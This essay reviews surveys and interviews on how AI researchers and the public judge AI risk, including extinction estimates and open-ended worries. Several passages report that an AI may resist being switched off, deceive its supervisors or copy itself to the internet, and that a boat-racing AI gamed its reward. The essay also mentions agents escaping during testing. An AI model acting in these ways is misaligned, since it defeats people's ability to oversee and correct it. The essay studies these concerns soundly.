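Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 invitation to participate after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher believes.

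That assumption can inflate an answer. A researcher might see a 50 percent chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10 percent chance that they turn out extremely badly if they do. She would have to answer 10 percent, although her overall estimate of the danger from them is only 5 percent. But this part of the objection doesn't apply to the main extinction question, which asked about "future AI advances" without that assumption. Its median was the same as for the question with the assumption, and its mean was higher.

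Dietterich's broader complaint, that merely asking for the probability of extinction treats it as a serious possibility, is harder to answer. A researcher who had never considered extinction may write 5 percent because zero seems dogmatic. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that it matters whether researchers consider existential risk a concern and that at least one survey should ask them. This is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't show that asking is harmless. Grace's longer reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, adds that half of the respondents had to consider everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, so for them at least, extinction was not the only danger raised. An open question, like the one University College London put to some 4,000 researchers, avoids suggesting extinction.

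Dietterich's refusal also raises the problem of who takes part. If sceptics read the questions and leave, the remaining answers will be too gloomy. AI Impacts has several replies:

- The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress".
- About 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and many of them had probably gone before the third page, where extinction first came up.
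- Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end.
- People who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

The last reply is the strongest. People who barely remember thinking about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn about it, so enthusiasts can't be responsible for the 5 percent.

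Nobody has properly counted the sceptics who declined to take the survey. A small informal poll cited by AI Impacts suggests that roughly 10 percent of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. Of every 100 people invited, 15 responded and 85 did not. If the poll is right and everyone who declined because of their opinions would have answered zero, including them would add eight or nine zeros. If the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the new median would be at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers. According to AI Impacts, the answer there was still 5 percent, so the median would fall only if considerably more sceptics had declined.

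AI Impacts also checked who the non-respondents were. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, concludes that most groups responded at similar rates. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia also responded less often, and since they gave higher estimates of the danger, the results slightly understate how much danger researchers see.

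Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected to how AI Impacts chose whom to invite. It left out the conferences devoted to AI and ethics, whose authors might have ranked the dangers differently, and a higher response rate would not correct for that omission. Still, AI Impacts wrote to every author at a fixed set of venues, which is stricter than what some other studies do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, including policy advisers and governance specialists. Of these, 163 came from 826 invitations that the researchers could track, and the other 109 came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. People who nominate themselves to assess the risks of AI presumably think those risks are important.

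Some critics also questioned the survey's funding, because AI Impacts has received money from organisations that support effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any funder, and that it paid respondents about $100,000 in total to reduce bias. The survey's published wording and subgroup breakdowns are more reassuring than either answer, because readers can check them without trusting the team's motives.

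Dietterich and Grace disagree less about the value of the survey's numbers than their dispute suggests. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that the answers are not a reliable guide to the truth. Grace draws a more modest conclusion, that the survey refutes the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Whether the median is 2, 5 or 10 percent hardly matters to that conclusion.

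### Tools and agents

Researchers agree more on what deserves work than on how likely a catastrophe is. In 2016, 47 percent wanted the field to give AI safety research a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68 percent in a separate survey that defined safety broadly, and AI Impacts found 70 percent in 2023. Experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe partly because they picture different things when they think of a future AI.

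In Field's survey of 111 experts, those who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, is that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

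These beliefs naturally go together. If AI is a tool, a catastrophe requires someone to misuse it or be careless with it, and switching it off is an obvious remedy. If AI has goals of its own, being switched off may get in the way of them. The argument for this rests on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI can't run a factory or cure a disease once someone has switched it off, so an AI with either goal has a reason to stay on, even though no engineer gave it a wish to survive.

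The correlations would look much the same if experts were spread evenly between the two views, so they don't show that experts form two camps, although Field describes the views as distinct clusters. The average ratings suggest a good deal of middle ground. Thirty-seven percent of experts agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, and 51 percent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, but the average rating for each statement was close to the neutral midpoint.

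AI Impacts' respondents also seem less convinced that AI will seek power than that it will surprise people. 82 percent thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only one of the 11 listed traits with a median below an even chance.

### Whether familiarity makes experts worry

Many of Field's experts did not know the argument from instrumental convergence well enough to accept or reject it. Only 21 percent said they knew the term well or knew "a fair amount" about it, while 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract says that 21 percent had "heard of" the term, which doesn't match the paper's table.) Of the other safety concepts, 47 percent knew at least a fair amount about the AI alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue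 human values and interests. Only 8 percent knew as much about coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Fifty-eight percent had never heard of scalable oversight or knew only the name. The term refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

Experts who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than rejecting it, and recommends that people communicating about AI safety start by explaining its concepts.

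The numbers behind this are small. If all 111 experts answered, about 26 of them were familiar with scalable oversight, and 15 percent of 26 is four people. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. Squared, that is about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for roughly 5 percent of the variation in that belief, and the rest must come from something else.

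Even a strong correlation would not show that learning the concepts makes people worry. A machine-learning student who already fears superintelligence has more reason to read about instrumental convergence than one who finds the idea silly. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who know the concepts well and are worried, may account for much of the gap.

Field's data would support the opposite conclusion equally well, that fear of AI comes from not knowing enough about how it works. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling how variables depend on one another. Readers who reject that conclusion because people simply specialise in different things should be equally careful about concluding that a lack of concern comes from not knowing enough.

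Field also ran a small experiment on whether reading about AI changes how concerned people are. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and afterwards. Three were warnings: one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about machines whose goals differ from ours, an older one by the technologist Bill Joy that discusses other technologies at length, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

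This is weak evidence against the idea that exposure to the arguments creates concern. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. A five-minute excerpt is also a poor substitute for months of study. A convincing test would be to admit students to an oversubscribed AI safety course by lottery and compare their views a year later with those of the students who missed out.

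In the AI Impacts survey, which has the same limits, respondents who had thought more about AI risk similarly gave higher probabilities. But those who had thought little about it still gave a median of 5 percent, so familiarity could explain why some experts are very worried, but not why so many are a little worried.

### What informed experts still dispute

People who know the arguments well still disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers worked at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and at universities such as Princeton and Stanford. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They expected AI to progress from assisting developers to doing the development itself,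 but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth, in which AI improves AI at an ever faster pace.

It is hard to say which group has the better view. Company researchers work closer to the newest systems, so they may notice signs of acceleration earlier, but they also chose, and are paid, to work at companies whose plans depend on rapid progress. The 25 interviews can show what kinds of disagreement exist, but not how common each position is.

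Experts also disagree about how software could kill people in the physical world. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the 2023 survey because its questions named no mechanism for extinction. Critics repeated this complaint after the warnings of September 2026. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project can easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, answers that making a pathogen requires the right sequence, temperature and environment, and that the process fails if any one of them is wrong. He says that if it were easy, drug design would be easy too.

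Xing's point lowers the probability of one route to catastrophe. People who are more worried tend to reply that they cannot list every route a superior intelligence might find, just as a novice cannot say which move will lose the game against a chess champion. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to such claims because, in her view, science requires claims that someone could prove or disprove. The two sides disagree about the burden of proof, that is, whether to require evidence of a danger before acting on it or evidence of safety before building the machine.

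Experts also disagree about what AI will be able to do, as well as whether it will be dangerous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of very hard mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this a chance of about 81 percent, and another quarter gave it 30 percent. If experts disagree this much about an event that mathematicians could verify, it is not surprising that they also disagree about the risk of extinction.

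At least one reason for being unconcerned has weakened over time. In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 22 percent thought AGI already existed and another 24 percent expected it within two years. Cybernews used a less demanding definition, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, so part of the difference comes from the definitions. Yet 52 percent also thought that reaching AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and experts who disagree about that will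 disagree about how urgent the danger is.

### Experts and the public on the same questions

Comparing researchers with the public across separate polls is risky. In September 2026, 64 percent of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which speed would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. The large gap between these results could mislead, because the polls were three eventful years apart and someone can find progress too fast for society's comfort and still expect it to turn out well. In the Cybernews poll, which was closer in time to AP-NORC's, almost 40 percent of researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. That poll had only 103 respondents, so the figure could easily be off by nine or ten points.

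A team led by Philipp Brauner at RWTH Aachen University avoided these problems by showing experts and the public the same scenarios. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes the study, which appeared in *AI & Society*. In early 2023 the researchers recruited 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mainly from Germany and the Netherlands. Each person rated a random selection from 71 scenarios, ranging from AI that tutors students to AI that destroys humanity. They judged how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky and how beneficial it was, and how positively or negatively they felt about it overall.

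| Scenario | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | Severe danger | Severe danger |
| AI carries out medical diagnoses | Positive | Positive |
| Humans lose control completely | High expectations and deep concern | Highly unlikely, and undesirable |
| AI makes political decisions or decides on warfare | Quick to see a severe threat | Less quick to see a severe threat |

On average, the experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They rated helpful applications, such as better healthcare and environmental protection, as more likely than the public did, but the most extreme dangers as less likely. The public's ratings varied less from one scenario to the next and stayed close to a general level of concern.

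A researcher could easily call a total loss of control highly unlikely, as experts did in the German study, and also give AI Impacts' 5 percent. The German study asked about the next ten years, while AI Impacts' main question had no time limit, and an outcome with a 5 percent chance is still unlikely.

The two groups also weighed benefits and risks differently. In their overall judgements, experts gave expected benefits about three times as much weight as perceived risks, while the public gave risks much more weight than the experts did. An expert and a citizen could therefore rate a scenario's benefits and risks identically and still disagree about it overall. Suppose both give it 2 points for benefit and 4 for risk. If the expert counts benefit three times, the total is 3 × 2 − 4 = 2, and the expert approves. If the citizen counts both equally, the total is 2 − 4 = −2, and the citizen disapproves.

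This calculation may get the order wrong, because people's overall feeling could have come first and shaped their ratings of risk and benefit. In both groups, the more beneficial people considered something, the less risky they rated it. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which someone who likes an idea tends to see its advantages and overlook its dangers. The study also can't isolate severity, since people may call a scenario "risky" because it would be terrible or because it seems likely to go wrong.

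The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, to predict the pace of AI progress, and later checks their predictions. One of its measures comes from METR, a group that tests AI on software tasks and ranks the tasks by how long they take a human expert. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey, launched in April 2026, that asked when an AI would succeed at 80 percent of tasks that take eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Their forecasts of the longest tasks AI would handle at that success rate at the end of 2026 were much closer, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

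The public thus expects slower progress than the experts do, at least on software tasks, and it did in the German study too. So the public's greater fear can't be explained by films and headlines leading people to overestimate what AI will soon be able to do. Some may be more afraid because they trust the people who build AI less, or because they expect others to receive the benefits, but neither study tested these explanations.

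The corrected wording in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also shows that experts were predicting what share of their own panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress fits best. The average expert's answer was 23 percent, which is not an estimate of the probability of rapid progress. An expert who gives rapid progress almost no chance could still answer 25 percent if he expects a quarter of his colleagues to choose that scenario.

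In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55 percent of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. The German results suggest that explaining the research better would settle only part of the disagreement. It might persuade some people that a total loss of control is less likely than they think, but when citizens give more weight to risk than experts do, that is not a misunderstanding that explanation could correct.

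## What people name in their own words

Researchers find out whether people think of extinction unprompted by asking open questions, such as "What worries you about AI?", and letting them answer in their own words. A poll question about extinction can't show this, because reading it makes people think about extinction.

### Why a list cannot measure salience

After the 2008 presidential election, pollsters asked Americans which issue had mattered most to their vote. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 58 percent of respondents who heard a list of five issues chose the economy, while 35 percent of those who heard no list named it.

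Recognising a worry takes less effort than recalling one. Someone who reads "loss of human control" on a list may sincerely agree that it worries them, even if they haven't thought about it for a year. If they have to name a worry themselves, they will probably write about something they have read, discussed or experienced lately. Unprompted answers, unlike prompted ones, therefore measure how readily a worry comes to mind.

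A list also discourages answers that aren't on it. In the 2008 poll, 43 percent of the people who weren't given the list named an issue that wasn't on it. Only 8 percent of those given the list did, though they were free to.

Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found in an experiment that answers to open questions reflect people's important concerns, on balance. Ferrario and Stantcheva, in *Open-ended survey questions elicit people’s first-order concerns*, add that people may answer with a gut reaction if they have never thought about a subject, or a more considered view if they have. They recommend asking closed questions as well.

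Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* explains that people skip open questions more often than closed ones because picking an option is quicker than writing. Earlier questions also influence the answers, so Pew generally puts its open questions near the beginning of a survey.

Researchers then turn thousands of sentences into percentages by sorting the answers into categories, a step called coding. Coders usually read a portion of the answers, draft a list of categories, revise it and then assign every answer to one or more categories. The percentages depend on how the coders define the categories. For example, "A terrorist could use AI to make a virus that kills everyone" might count as malicious use, existential risk or both.

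### What AI researchers worry about

The largest collection of such answers from AI researchers comes from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked people who had recently written about AI, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team gathered 43,325 papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, identified 165,226 authors and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and participants were unpaid.

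The paper's response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey. The analysis covers the 4,260 people who finished the survey and consented, about 4 percent of those invited. They worked in 92 countries, a quarter in the United States. Seventy-seven percent were at universities or research organisations, and 81 percent were men. The survey was only in English. O'Donovan and colleagues concede that people who choose to answer such questions probably don't represent the whole field.

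The open question received 3,718 answers. The team tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and coded the answers by hand instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team discussed and cut to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the percentages add up to about 137%.

| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
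| Malicious use | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI replacing workers | 7.1% |
| Public understanding | Non-experts misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| General societal impacts | Changes to relationships, norms and social structures | 5.2% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
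| Bias | Unfair outcomes | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with about 126 answers. Two of the seven largest categories, public understanding and hype, are complaints about how people talk about AI, and a pollster listing dangers would probably have left both out. One percent of answers were about the fear that progress in AI might stall.

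O'Donovan and colleagues also gave the researchers a list of possible harms, and the answers differed from those given without it. The three harms that researchers chose most often from the list were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Without the list, misinformation was still a common answer, but "privacy" and "training data" together accounted for at most 5.1 percent of answers. Part of the difference is because researchers could choose several harms from the list, while the open question asked for one.

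A 2023 British survey had given the public the same list, and they chose the same top three as the researchers. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction. The two groups differed far more on benefits. Thirty-six percent of the British public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of researchers.

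### Why 3 percent can agree with 5 percent

Karanam did most of the coding and was struck by how varied and immediate the worries were. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". But the survey can't support that answer, because respondents were asked for one worry and a person can have several.

The share of researchers who name a risk as their biggest worry is very weak evidence of how likely they think it is. A researcher might be 90 percent sure that AI-generated misinformation will damage elections and give extinction a 5 percent chance. Asked what worries her most, she may well write "misinformation". If every researcher answered this way, the median probability of extinction would be 5 percent, as AI Impacts found in 2023, but nobody would name extinction, just as if they all thought it impossible.

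The risks people name depend on more than how likely they think each one is. Some people may leave out extinction because they can do nothing about it, or because another risk, such as misinformation, is closer to their own work. Others may think extinction is likely but not mention it because they expect it to happen after their lifetime.

O'Donovan and colleagues have a good case for asking the open question anyway. They object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as forecasters with privileged knowledge and decides in advance which danger matters. An open question lets researchers say they care more about hype or the power of a few companies. For finding out what researchers would like to discuss, the 3,718 sentences are more useful than a median probability estimate.

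The same team goes further and calls the 3 percent a corrective to "the 'AI safety' focus on long-term, speculative risks". But the survey only asked researchers for their greatest worry, so the figure doesn't show that they compared the risks and judged existential risk unimportant. The team also concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rather than as potential superintelligence. Yet 51 percent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24 percent disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so some respondents may have had a fairly ordinary technology in mind.

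The 3 percent also depends on how the coders divided the answers. They put worries about powerful AI into at least five categories: alignment and control (4.0 percent), existential risk (3.4), advanced AI (2.0), safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). One respondent in the "disempowerment" category feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. AI Impacts' question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could easily have covered that fear. The five shares add up to 12 percent, but some answers may have been counted in more than one category, so the combined group is between 4 and 12 percent.

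At the top of that range, the group would be larger than any single category in the table. But other categories can be merged too, and O'Donovan and colleagues did so when they reported that nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Even using the highest count for powerful AI, researchers named harmful use about twice as often.

Some worries about how AI is used may be about catastrophes, such as an engineered virus, so 3.4 percent isn't the share of researchers with any catastrophe in mind. The order of the top two categories also means little. Karanam notes that few people who wrote about misuse said who would misuse AI, or how, and the published table's example of "misuse" is that AI can be "misused in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malicious use.

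Researchers' concerns varied with what they expected from AI. About 5 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't. Only 2 percent of the first group named hype, compared with 10 percent of the second. The great majority of those who expected AGI worried most about something other than existential risk or alignment. Researchers who expected AGI were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting very powerful AI doesn't necessarily make people cautious.

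The paper appeared in March 2026, but these worries date from the summer of 2024, before the hacking incident and resignation of 2026. Such news tends to change which worries come to mind most readily, so a repeat of the survey could produce a different ranking even if nobody had changed their view of how likely each risk is.

### What researchers said when they heard the arguments

Written answers are often a single sentence, but an interviewer can ask what the person meant. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Stanford researcher Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers over Zoom. Gates (2022) describes interim results from 86 of these interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

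Gates emailed people with papers at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML and, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, paid them to take part. The email didn't mention AI safety, so people shouldn't have signed up because of that subject. But the response rate was very low, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people.

The interviews began with an open-ended question about what most excited and worried researchers. Like the later answers in London, their worries ranged widely, and they included bias, privacy, surveillance and military applications. Some feared that companies would push academics out of the field, and others feared that AI progress would stall for decades. Most researchers had never thought about what the world might look like in 50 years.

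Only then did Gates turn to the case for existential risk, in three steps:

1. When will AI have the general abilities needed to, say, run a company?
2. Will highly intelligent systems fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and is that dangerous?
3. Will such systems have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off, and is that dangerous?

Gates illustrates the second step with a boat-racing game. The designers wanted an AI to win races but rewarded it for scoring points. The AI found a corner of the course where it could go round in circles collecting points, and never finished the race.

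Researchers accepted the second step, about designers' intentions, more readily than the third, about switching off. Across all 97 interviews, 55 people called the argument about designers' intentions valid at some point. Gates thinks they accepted it partly because they already see existing systems fail to do what their designers intended. The argument about switching off had no such examples in 2022, and Gates suspects its alarming conclusion also made people reluctant to accept it.

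Some researchers rejected the first step, so the rest of the argument never got started. They said that current progress didn't point towards general AI, that it would need a body or a different technical approach, or that human creativity was special. Others accepted that such AI might come but did not think it would be dangerous. Gates often argued back:

| Objection | Gates's reply |
|---|---|
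| Designers will test a system and fix its faults. | If it resists being switched off, there may be only one attempt. |
| Humans have conflicting values too. | Very advanced AI could be more powerful than most people, and its values more alien. |
| People can physically stop it. | It may expect that and copy itself to the internet. |
| Humans will supervise it. | It may think better than its supervisor and deceive them. |
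| Nobody needs to tell it that it can be switched off. | It will probably work that out from dealing with the world. |
| It is too early to know how future systems will fail. | A good point if such systems are centuries away, but they may be decades away or less. |

Several of these objections are about timing or engineering, so new evidence could weaken or strengthen them. "We'll test it first" is less reassuring after OpenAI's agents escaped during testing in July 2026. That incident doesn't show that AI systems want to survive, though, and someone could reply that engineers find such faults by testing.

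Other researchers thought misuse was a bigger problem than AI with the wrong goals, or that nuclear war and other threats were worse. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates thinks the war influenced some of the answers. The same people might have talked less about nuclear weapons a few months earlier.

Field used an AI model to extract the main objections from 42 of the interview transcripts, then turned them into statements for a survey of 111 experts. The survey could therefore measure how many experts agree with objections that people had raised in the interviews.

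### How the public pictures AI

Researchers mostly know what kind of system they are worrying about, but members of the public may be picturing a robot, a chatbot, office software or something that pursues its own goals. What they picture affects which dangers come to mind. A robot most readily suggests physical harm, while a chatbot is more likely to suggest false answers or users who stop thinking. As with experts, people who see AI as a tool tend to worry about misuse, while those who see it as an agent tend to worry about losing control of it.

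In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) invited 5,023 American adults to describe AI's risks and benefits in their own words. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57 percent rated the risks for society as high. New Space Economy (2025) lists the main reasons that this group gave:

- weaker human abilities and connections: 27 percent
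- less accurate information: 18 percent
- loss of human control over AI: 17 percent
- malicious use, such as scams and hacking: 11 percent
- job losses: 9 percent

The most common answer included fears that AI would make people lazy or worse at creative and critical thinking. These fears seem to be more about chatbots than robots, and some respondents may have been describing their own habits.

Seventeen percent of the 57 percent, or about 10 percent of all adults, named loss of control, a fairly high share for a danger that few people can have experienced. Some of them may not have had a rogue AI in mind, because people who complain that nobody controls AI may mean that governments have failed to regulate it.

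Surprisingly few people, 9 percent, named jobs in the Pew survey. In the ABC poll of October 2026, 65 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. The gap isn't due only to ABC giving people a list, because the Pew survey was more than a year older and asked people to explain an answer they had already given. Still, it suggests that many people who agree that AI threatens jobs would first mention something else.

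Robots were more prominent in an earlier British survey, reported in *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019). The online sample of 1,078 people was weighted to match the UK population, and those who had heard of AI were asked to describe it as they would to a friend. Of the 622 who did, 42 percent wrote about computers doing things like learning or making decisions, and 25 percent mentioned robots. The abstract's claim that a quarter "thought it meant robots" is a little too strong, because someone who calls AI "the brain inside a robot" has mentioned robots without confusing the two.

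Although the question didn't ask about feelings, 7.7 percent of the answers expressed anxiety, and 36 people wrote little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy". Cave and colleagues think this suggests that some people see AI as inherently bad. They also worry that picturing a robot draws attention to armed machines and away from problems like biased algorithms. An older survey for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, fits that concern. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reports that Britons were more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than in systems that predict crime or diagnose disease.

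The descriptions offer little direct evidence that films shape how people picture AI. Only 14 of the 622 mentioned fiction. *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* came up twice each, and six people mentioned the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, whose title is the term they had to explain. But people may not remember where they got an idea, so a film could shape someone's picture of AI without appearing in their description.

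When Cave and colleagues later asked all respondents about the idea that AI might make computers "more powerful than us", 44 percent said they had come across it in the media or in conversation. Forty-five percent were concerned about it, and 30 percent thought it likely to come true. Among respondents with lower incomes and less education, 39 percent had heard of it, compared with 47 percent of the rest. This surprised Cave and colleagues, because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI stories with a picture of the Terminator. More men than women had heard of the idea, and they suggest this may have to do with science fiction having long been aimed at male audiences.

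Films also seem to influence sceptics. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed were frustrated that the public associates AI with the Terminator. In the London survey, one researcher used HAL 9000 and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films, to explain what they were *not* worried about. An argument about loss of control can therefore fail because it reminds listeners of a film they consider silly, even if the speaker never mentions one.

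These pictures may differ elsewhere. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) notes that much of the research on public views of AI comes from Western, English-speaking countries, and the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* also covers the English-speaking West. In Britain, more people were concerned than excited about AI as the "perfect friend", but Cave and colleagues point out that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about the idea.

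### When people have time to discuss it

Sixty-two percent of respondents in the British survey disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some blamed companies or governments, some thought technology would advance regardless, and one wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Citizens' panels and public dialogues are meant to address that complaint. Organisers bring together ordinary people, give them information, let them question specialists and give them time to discuss what they have learned.

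A discussion panel can reveal reasons that a poll misses. A participant who starts by saying "robots" can explain what she thinks the robot would do, and she may drop the idea after learning that most AI has no body. But a panel of 40 people can't provide reliable national percentages. Its conclusions also depend on who chose the speakers and reading material.

Gates's interviews give some idea of how much an informed conversation can change what people think and do, although the participants were AI researchers and talked to one interviewer instead of to each other. Thirty of the 97 said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of those 30 also estimated when it would. Twenty-four of the 58 people Gates asked said they had changed their minds about something during the interview. When Gates contacted participants again five to six months later, 51 percent reported a lasting effect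 on their beliefs and 15 percent said they had done something new at work because of the interview.

These numbers probably overstate the effect on a typical researcher. Gates tended not to ask participants whether they had changed their minds if they seemed frustrated or unlikely to have done so, and people may give a kinder answer to an interviewer who remembers them. Gates, who believed there was "a very good possibility" of an early death from AGI, also chose the arguments and replied to the objections. An equally well-prepared sceptic might have persuaded some of the same people of the opposite view.

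Gates found the audience at a talk on existential risk even more receptive than the researchers. After presenting the case for existential risk for 23 minutes and summarizing the interviews, Gates put the same two arguments to the audience and asked for replies in the chat. Most people agreed with both. They had chosen to attend, had just heard one side of the argument and could presumably read each other's replies. To find out what people think after weighing the evidence, a panel would need to hear from both sides and record its members' views before anyone spoke.

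## Experiments on how AI risk is described

The people at Gates's talk heard only one version of the case for existential risk, so nobody can say how they would have reacted to a talk about engineered viruses or lost jobs. Similarly, if a poll showed that people who read articles about extinction worry more about AI than people who don't, it wouldn't show whether the articles worried them or whether worried people read more of these articles.

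An experiment rules out the second explanation by randomly assigning participants to read different texts. With enough participants, the groups will closely resemble each other in age, politics, earlier worries and even traits that nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance could explain, the texts must have caused the difference. But random assignment doesn't make volunteers from a survey website typical of their country, and if the texts differ in several ways, it doesn't show which part had the effect.

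### Three versions of the extinction question

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What might cause the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
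| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Researchers gave a higher probability to human extinction from an inability to control advanced AI than to human extinction from AI advances, even though the first outcome is one form of the second and so can't be more probable. The means differed by 3.2 points, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a hundred surveys with samples of this size. The 2022 survey had shown the same pattern, with medians of 10 percent for extinction from an inability to control AI and 5 percent for extinction from AI advances. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent.

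The most likely explanation is that the second question describes how the catastrophe would happen, which makes it easier to imagine. Tim van Erven had complained that the survey named no mechanism for extinction. Naming one seems to have raised researchers' estimates, although a sceptic might expect estimates to fall once researchers had a particular mechanism to examine.

With the 100-year limit, the median stayed at 5 percent, and the mean fell so little that chance could explain the drop. The limit should have lowered the estimates, since it excludes every later catastrophe. Perhaps researchers expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, which would fit their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. They may also have paid little attention to the limit.

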